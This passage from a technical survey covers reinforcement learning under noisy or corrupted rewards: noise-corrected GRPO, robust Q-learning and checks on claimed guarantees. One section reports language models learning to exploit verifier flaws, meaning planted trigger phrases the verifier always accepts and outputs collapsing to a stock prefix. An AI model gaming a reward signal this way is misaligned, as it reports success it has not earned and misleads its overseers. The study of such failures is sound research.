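−J · p²(1−p)² / (standard deviation of recorded rewards).

Accuracy therefore rises to 100% if J > 0, does not change if J = 0 and falls to zero if J < 0. They conclude that noise affects how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy, and that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with true rewards. Their equation implies a larger slowdown at high accuracy. With FP = FN = 25%, reducing p from 50% to 1% takes about five times as many steps, and reducing it to 0.01% takes over 40 times as many. The proof assumes infinitely large groups and probabilities that training can adjust separately for each prompt, so it gives no finite-sample guarantee.

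### Correcting random errors

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random reward errors lower final accuracy when the training objective includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. If that model is right half the time, the false-positive rate is 10%, the false-negative rate is 20% and β = 1, their recursion converges to an accuracy of 82%, compared with nearly 100% for true rewards. But at β = 0.1, the shortfall is less than one in ten million. The theorem therefore explains large drops in accuracy only when the penalty is strong.

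Their correction replaces each recorded reward r with (r − FP)/J, whose average equals the true reward. With FP = 10% and FN = 20%, an acceptance counts as 1.29 and a rejection as −0.14. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, subtracting the group mean removes the shift, leaving only the division by J. The correction then gives rewards more weight relative to the penalty, but it cannot identify which responses the verifier misjudged. In ordinary GRPO, standardisation would cancel the correction completely, so the method also estimates the variance of the true rewards.

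The user has to estimate FP and FN from labelled examples. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that m correct and m incorrect examples determine J to within a relative error t, with failure probability δ, if

m ≥ 2·log(4/δ)/(t²J²).

For t = 10% and δ = 5%, this is about 1,800 examples of each kind at J = 0.7 and 88,000 at J = 0.1. This finite-sample guarantee applies to the estimated error rates and does not bound the trained model's error.

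The table gives measured accuracy in per cent for Dr. GRPO with artificial random errors. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model and test | FP, FN | True rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
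| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10%, 20% | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 10%, 20% | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |

The correction helped in every row, but the loss of accuracy does not depend on error rates alone. Llama-3.2-3B lost almost no accuracy at error rates that halved the accuracy of Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected noise than with true rewards, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to regularization. Another possible reason is the extra weight on rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each policy change. In a short test, restoring this limit raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

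With real reward models, whose errors need not be random, the correction raised GSM8K scores by 2.3 to 6.7 points. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests two corrections at a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. One of the corrections needs only the false-negative rate. With either correction, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts stayed close to the share with true rewards.

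Other experiments found greater tolerance of faulty rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained on true rewards. With 50% reversed, J = 0 and the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

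A verifier's errors are often systematic. Suppose that on a hard prompt a model gives the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, and once in 100 it writes a wrong answer containing a phrase that the verifier always accepts. Ten of every eleven accepted responses are then wrong, even though FP is only about 1% and J is about 0.99, so training mostly reinforces the phrase. As the phrase becomes more common, the fraction of corrupted rewards grows, whereas the guarantees in earlier sections fix ε or C in advance. Filtering outliers does not help, because false rewards have the same value as correct ones, 1.

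Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in the verifier for arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted any response containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Such errors also arise unintentionally. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a language-model judge, and 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:".

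In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a reliable verifier every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using one every second step. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of whether the corrections for known error rates work against errors that a model can exploit.

Zhu and Kang tested errors that are neither random nor exploitable by replacing correct answers in the answer key with wrong answers that the model tends to give. Average accuracy on five benchmarks dropped by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. The correction that needs only FN failed even with the true rates, because these errors depend on the question.

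### Why random rewards can raise accuracy

When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards (J = 0), its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gain seems to contradict the theory, which predicts no systematic change.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's limit on policy changes amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training activates memorised answers. This has some support, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model completes 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards mainly change how varied the responses are, and notes that Qwen-Math is highly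 sensitive to prompt format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on random tokens. The results depended strongly on whether mathematical instructions accompanied the tokens. The proposed explanation is that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. These observations concern particular models, but together they show that rising accuracy under noisy rewards is weak evidence that the rewards carried useful information.

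### Neural-network policies

Fan and colleagues' theorem comes closest to covering neural networks under adversarial corruption, since it does not require linear features. But it requires the first and second derivatives of every action's log-probability to stay below fixed limits for all θ. A network with several layers generally violates this condition, because the derivative with respect to one layer's weights grows with the weights of the next. Keeping all weights within a fixed range can restore the condition for smooth networks, but the guarantee would still bound only the size of the gradient.

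When reward errors are random and FP and FN are known, El Mansouri and colleagues' correction of Dr. GRPO gives an unbiased gradient for any differentiable policy, including a language model. But an unbiased gradient at each step does not determine the result of thousands of steps. Their result on final accuracy, like Rad and colleagues', assumes that response probabilities can be adjusted freely, whereas a network's parameters affect many prompts at once. None of these theorems bounds the accuracy of a language model after a stated number of faulty rewards.

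## Setting the parameters and testing a claimed guarantee

Tabular robust Q-learning has bounds on its final error, but they hold only if the user supplies several numbers that are seldom known exactly: the corruption fraction, the probability of visiting the rarest state-action pair, the scale of the uncorrupted rewards and, for data from a single trajectory, the mixing time. The user must also fix the number of steps T in advance, because the step size depends on it.

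### What the user must supply

| Input | How to estimate it | If set too low | If set too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Verify a random sample of records | False rewards can eventually determine the cut-offs | Larger error and more data per pair; no valid cut-offs from 1/24 upwards |
| λ_min | Count visits | Larger step size and more noise | Part of the starting error remains |
| Reward scale (σ̄, σ̃) | Knowledge of the system | The learner rejects correct estimates | Weaker protection against rare failures |
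| Mixing time | Estimate it from the path | The kept records may be dependent | The learner discards usable data |

The learner can count its visits reliably because the adversary in these models never alters the current state or action. If 4,000 equally likely state-action pairs have had 100 visits each on average, the smallest count will be about 67 by chance, so the estimate of λ_min will be a third too low. Underestimating λ_min is safer than overestimating it. Setting it to a quarter of its true value makes Robust Async-Q's step size four times too large, which multiplies the proven bound on statistical error by between two and four. Setting it to ten times its true value makes the step size a tenth of what it should be, and after 10⁸ steps about 16% of the starting error remains. Stopping a correctly tuned run after a tenth of its planned steps has the same effect. Maity and Mitra point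 out that finite-sample guarantees for a learner tuned by its own visit counts seem to be missing even for uncorrupted data.

Hsu and colleagues (2015) and Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) provide estimators for the mixing time. Overestimating it twofold halves the number of usable records, while underestimating it twofold can invalidate the proof. In the two-state example, such an underestimate would reduce the spacing between kept records from 576 steps to 288. The proof's bound on the probability that the kept records differ from independent draws would then rise from 2.5% to above 100%, so it would no longer guarantee anything. The learner might still do well, because records 288 steps apart are nearly independent in this example.

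The reward scale is harder to estimate safely. Corrupted rewards can inflate the ordinary standard deviation without limit, while robust measures of spread can miss rare uncorrupted rewards. If a reward is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, the middle half of the data has no spread, although the standard deviation is about 10.

Suppose the user sets both σ̄ and σ̃ to 1, but one action has a mean reward of 20. In the earlier example with 4,000 pairs, the rejection threshold falls from about 25 after the burn-in to 15 at the end of the run. The learner accepts the correct estimate at first but later replaces it with 0, so more data make the table worse. Robust Async-RAQ avoids this with a growing threshold, tᵖ. Maity and Mitra recommend p between 5 and 10, but even at p = 5 the threshold exceeds 10⁴⁰ after 10⁸ steps, so it hardly limits the damage from a failed estimate.

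### Guessing the corruption fraction

The user cannot estimate ε from the rewards alone, because the same data can come from genuine rewards with rare large values or from falsified ones, so outside evidence is needed. If 300 randomly chosen records are checked and all are correct, ε is below 1% with 95% confidence. This check is weak against an adversary who concentrates on one state-action pair, since a random sample may contain no record of that pair. Checking 300 records for each of 4,000 pairs would take 1.2 million verifications. Regret-based methods such as COBE do not need an estimate of ε.

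The theorems need only an upper bound on ε, but a loose bound weakens the guarantee and increases the amount of data required. If the true value is 0.01 and the user assumes 0.04, the corruption term doubles (from 1 to 2 when σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, ignoring constants). At δ = 0.01, the estimator also needs about 50,800 records per pair instead of 2,674.

The actual error can grow much more than twofold. For example, a reward might be 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. With a long record and an assumed ε of 0.01, the Huber version of the trimmed mean places its cut-offs 12% from each end of the sorted rewards, at 0 and 1, and the estimate is close to 0.4. With an assumed ε of 0.04, the cut-offs move to 48% from each end, where both are 0, so the estimate is also 0. If the learner collects this reward at every step, it estimates a value of 0 instead of 4, and more data does not help. Clipping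 rewards to their known range avoids this error and does not require ε.

Underestimating ε may do no visible harm for a long time, so a short test would miss the mistake. The trimming level contains a term that shrinks as records accumulate, and early on this term alone provides protection. With the failure probabilities of the 4,000-pair example, a learner run with ε = 0 still trims more than 1% at each end until a pair has about 370,000 records. Enormous false rewards that make up 1% of the records can determine a cut-off only after that point.

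Once the cut-offs fail, very large false rewards push the estimate over the rejection threshold, and Robust Async-Q replaces it with 0. An adversary can do more harm with smaller values that keep the wrong estimate just inside the threshold.

### Memory, and whether the method is still model-free

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number per state-action pair, so 4,000 pairs at 8 bytes each take 32 kilobytes. Robust Async-Q also stores every reward, which takes 800 megabytes after 10⁸ steps. BR-Async-Q clears its records after each epoch, but its epochs must be long. If an epoch lasts the 62 million steps calculated earlier, its rewards and look-ahead values take about a gigabyte.

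Half of that is unnecessary, because the learner could average the look-ahead values using a running sum and a count for each pair. The rewards are harder to handle, because computing a trimmed mean requires ranking them. Maity and Mitra suggest replacing the trimmed mean with an online robust estimator, which processes records one at a time and keeps only a compact summary, citing Yao and Sundaram (2022).

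One way to do this is to adapt the two-part trimmed mean. The learner could set the cut-offs from an initial sample of fixed size, discard the sample, and then add each clipped reward to a running sum. It would store only two cut-offs, a sum and a count per pair, which take 128 kilobytes for 4,000 pairs. Because the cut-offs would be fixed after the initial sample, that sample would have to be large enough to keep their error comparable to the corruption term. An adversary who can choose when to corrupt data could also concentrate on that sample.

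Robust Async-Q is model-free in the sense used here, even though it stores rewards. It does not meet a stricter definition that also requires memory to grow more slowly than the table of transition probabilities, because its memory grows with T. With 100 states and 40 actions, a model-based learner needs at most 400,000 transition counts, or 3.2 megabytes, which is 250 times less than the reward history above. The model-based learner would also need robust reward estimates, but low memory is no longer a reason to prefer the model-free method.

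BR-Async-Q is also close to a model-based method. Averaging the look-ahead values of an epoch gives exactly the same result as estimating the transition probabilities from that epoch and applying them to the frozen table, although the algorithm never computes these probabilities explicitly. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* describes its algorithm as a blend of model-based and model-free ideas.

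### The published simulations

Maity and Mitra tested their asynchronous algorithms on simulated grid-worlds and three standard games. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid without falling into a hole. In CliffWalking, it takes a short path beside a cliff, and in Taxi, it picks up and drops off a passenger. They tested the batched algorithm on a separate grid-world.

| Environment | False rewards | ε |
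|---|---|---|
| 25 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.7 | Shifted by −10⁴ | 0.1% to 1% |
| 50 states, 20 actions, γ = 0.9 | Shifted by −10⁵ | 0.1% to 1% |
| 100 states, 50 actions, γ = 0.9 | Shifted by −10ᵗ at step t | 0.1% to 1% |
| FrozenLake | Goal reward of 1 becomes −10 to −10⁹ | 10% to 30% |
| CliffWalking | Penalty of −100 becomes +10 to +10⁵ | 10% to 30% |
| Taxi | Delivery reward of 20 becomes −10 to −10⁶ | 10% to 30% |
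| Batched algorithm: 100 states, 40 actions, γ = 0.5 | −10⁶ or −10⁸, plus random next states | 0.1% to 20% |

Ordinary Q-learning made large errors throughout, while the robust versions settled near Q*. Maity and Mitra also ran a test without corruption, drawing the rewards from a heavy-tailed distribution with a variance of up to 10. Ordinary Q-learning again did much worse, so the robust method can be useful even when nobody is falsifying data.

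The attacks on the grid-worlds were crude. In the smallest grid-world, shifting 1% of rewards by −10⁴ lowers every mean reward by 100 and every entry in the table to which ordinary Q-learning converges by 333, although no true value exceeds about 33. Because every entry falls by the same amount, the table would still rank the actions correctly. The attack therefore demonstrates a large error in the values but provides little evidence about the effect on the policy.

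The theorem's bound is also too loose to test on this grid-world. With 250 equally visited pairs, σ̃ = 10 and ε = 0.01, the corruption term is about 830 before constants, while a table of zeros would be off by at most about 33.

The attacks on the games were better targeted, because they falsified the rewards that matter most to the policy. They also made training scores misleading. In CliffWalking, false rewards for falling off the cliff can raise the recorded total while the policy gets worse, and in Taxi the total can stay low while the policy improves. Maity and Mitra therefore ran the learned policies in uncorrupted versions of these two games, where the best CliffWalking route scores −13. A user whose only source of rewards is corrupted cannot repeat this check.

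The theorems don't cover any of the three game experiments. The estimator's analysis requires ε below 1/24, or about 4.2%. At ε = 30%, the prescribed trimming level would be at least 360%, so the experiments must have used a different level. The theorems also assume a fixed behaviour policy, but in FrozenLake the learner mostly followed its current table while training.

Maity and Mitra also measured success differently in FrozenLake, comparing the true value of the learned policy with the optimum rather than the learned table with Q*. Suppose the learner estimated the goal reward by a median, the noise were normal with a variance of 2, and 30% of the goal rewards were enormous negative numbers. The estimate would be about 0.2 instead of 1. Every other step has a mean reward of 0, so walking to the goal would still be the best policy, and the gap between the learned policy's value and the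 optimum could be zero despite the large error in the table.

The batched tests are even further from meeting their theorem's conditions. For 4,000 equally visited pairs, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's stated condition requires epochs of about 8.6 million steps, and valid cut-offs at ε_R = 0.005 require about 51 million. The experiment that varied the epoch length used at most 10,000 steps per epoch. The runs at ε = 0.2 also violate Maity and Mitra's own looser condition on the estimator, which allows at most 1/12.

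Short epochs cause error even without corruption. When a state-action pair goes unvisited in an epoch, BR-Async-Q sets both of the pair's estimates to 0, and a step size near 1/2 then roughly halves its Q-table entry. Even with epochs of 10,000 steps, at least 8% of the 4,000 pairs go unvisited on average, so more than 300 entries are halved. With epochs of 1,000 steps, at least 78% of pairs go unvisited. If the experiments followed the published algorithm, part of the improvement from longer epochs comes from visiting more of the pairs.

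A simulation that meets a theorem's conditions can expose a mistake if the error exceeds the bound more often than the theorem allows. Simulations can also show that an algorithm works against a particular attack or, as these experiments suggest, outside the conditions of its proof. They cannot confirm a worst-case guarantee, because they test only a few of the possible adversaries.

### Judging a claimed guarantee

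1. **Identify the corruption model.** Check what the adversary can falsify, whether it can choose when to strike, and whether the limit applies to records, total change or participants. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, prove that the effect of hostile agents on federated Q-learning vanishes as each honest agent collects more data. This does not contradict the permanent √ε term for corrupted records, because the honest agents' own data are true.

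2. **Check the error measure.** A bound may concern the largest table error, its average square, the policy's lost reward or regret. A corruption term of order ε in a squared error corresponds to √ε in the error itself. Also check whether the bound holds on average or with a stated probability.

3. **Insert your own γ, λ_min, ε and reward scale.** Include the constants if the proof gives them. Then compare the result with the error of a table of zeros. If the bound is larger, it provides no useful assurance for your problem.

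4. **List everything the learner must know.** Repeat the calculation with the values you could defend, such as an upper bound on ε from an audit. Check the conditions inside the algorithm too, since the conditions printed with the theorem may be weaker than those its estimator needs.

5. **Run it without corruption, then attack it in several ways.** The uncorrupted run shows how much error comes from too little data. Next, try enormous false rewards, with opposite signs for competing actions. For a trimmed mean with valid cut-offs, these do the most damage to a single estimate, because raising a false reward never lowers the result. Methods that discard suspicious records also need tests with values just inside their limits. If the guarantee claims to cover an adversary who chooses when to strike, concentrate the false records on the rarest pair and at the end of the run.

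6. **Include falsifications that look ordinary.** Suppose two actions pay 1 with probabilities 0.504 and 0.496, and otherwise 0. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can insert zeros for the better action and ones for the other. The recorded means become 0.499 and 0.501, which reverses their order, although every false reward is a value that honest records also contain.
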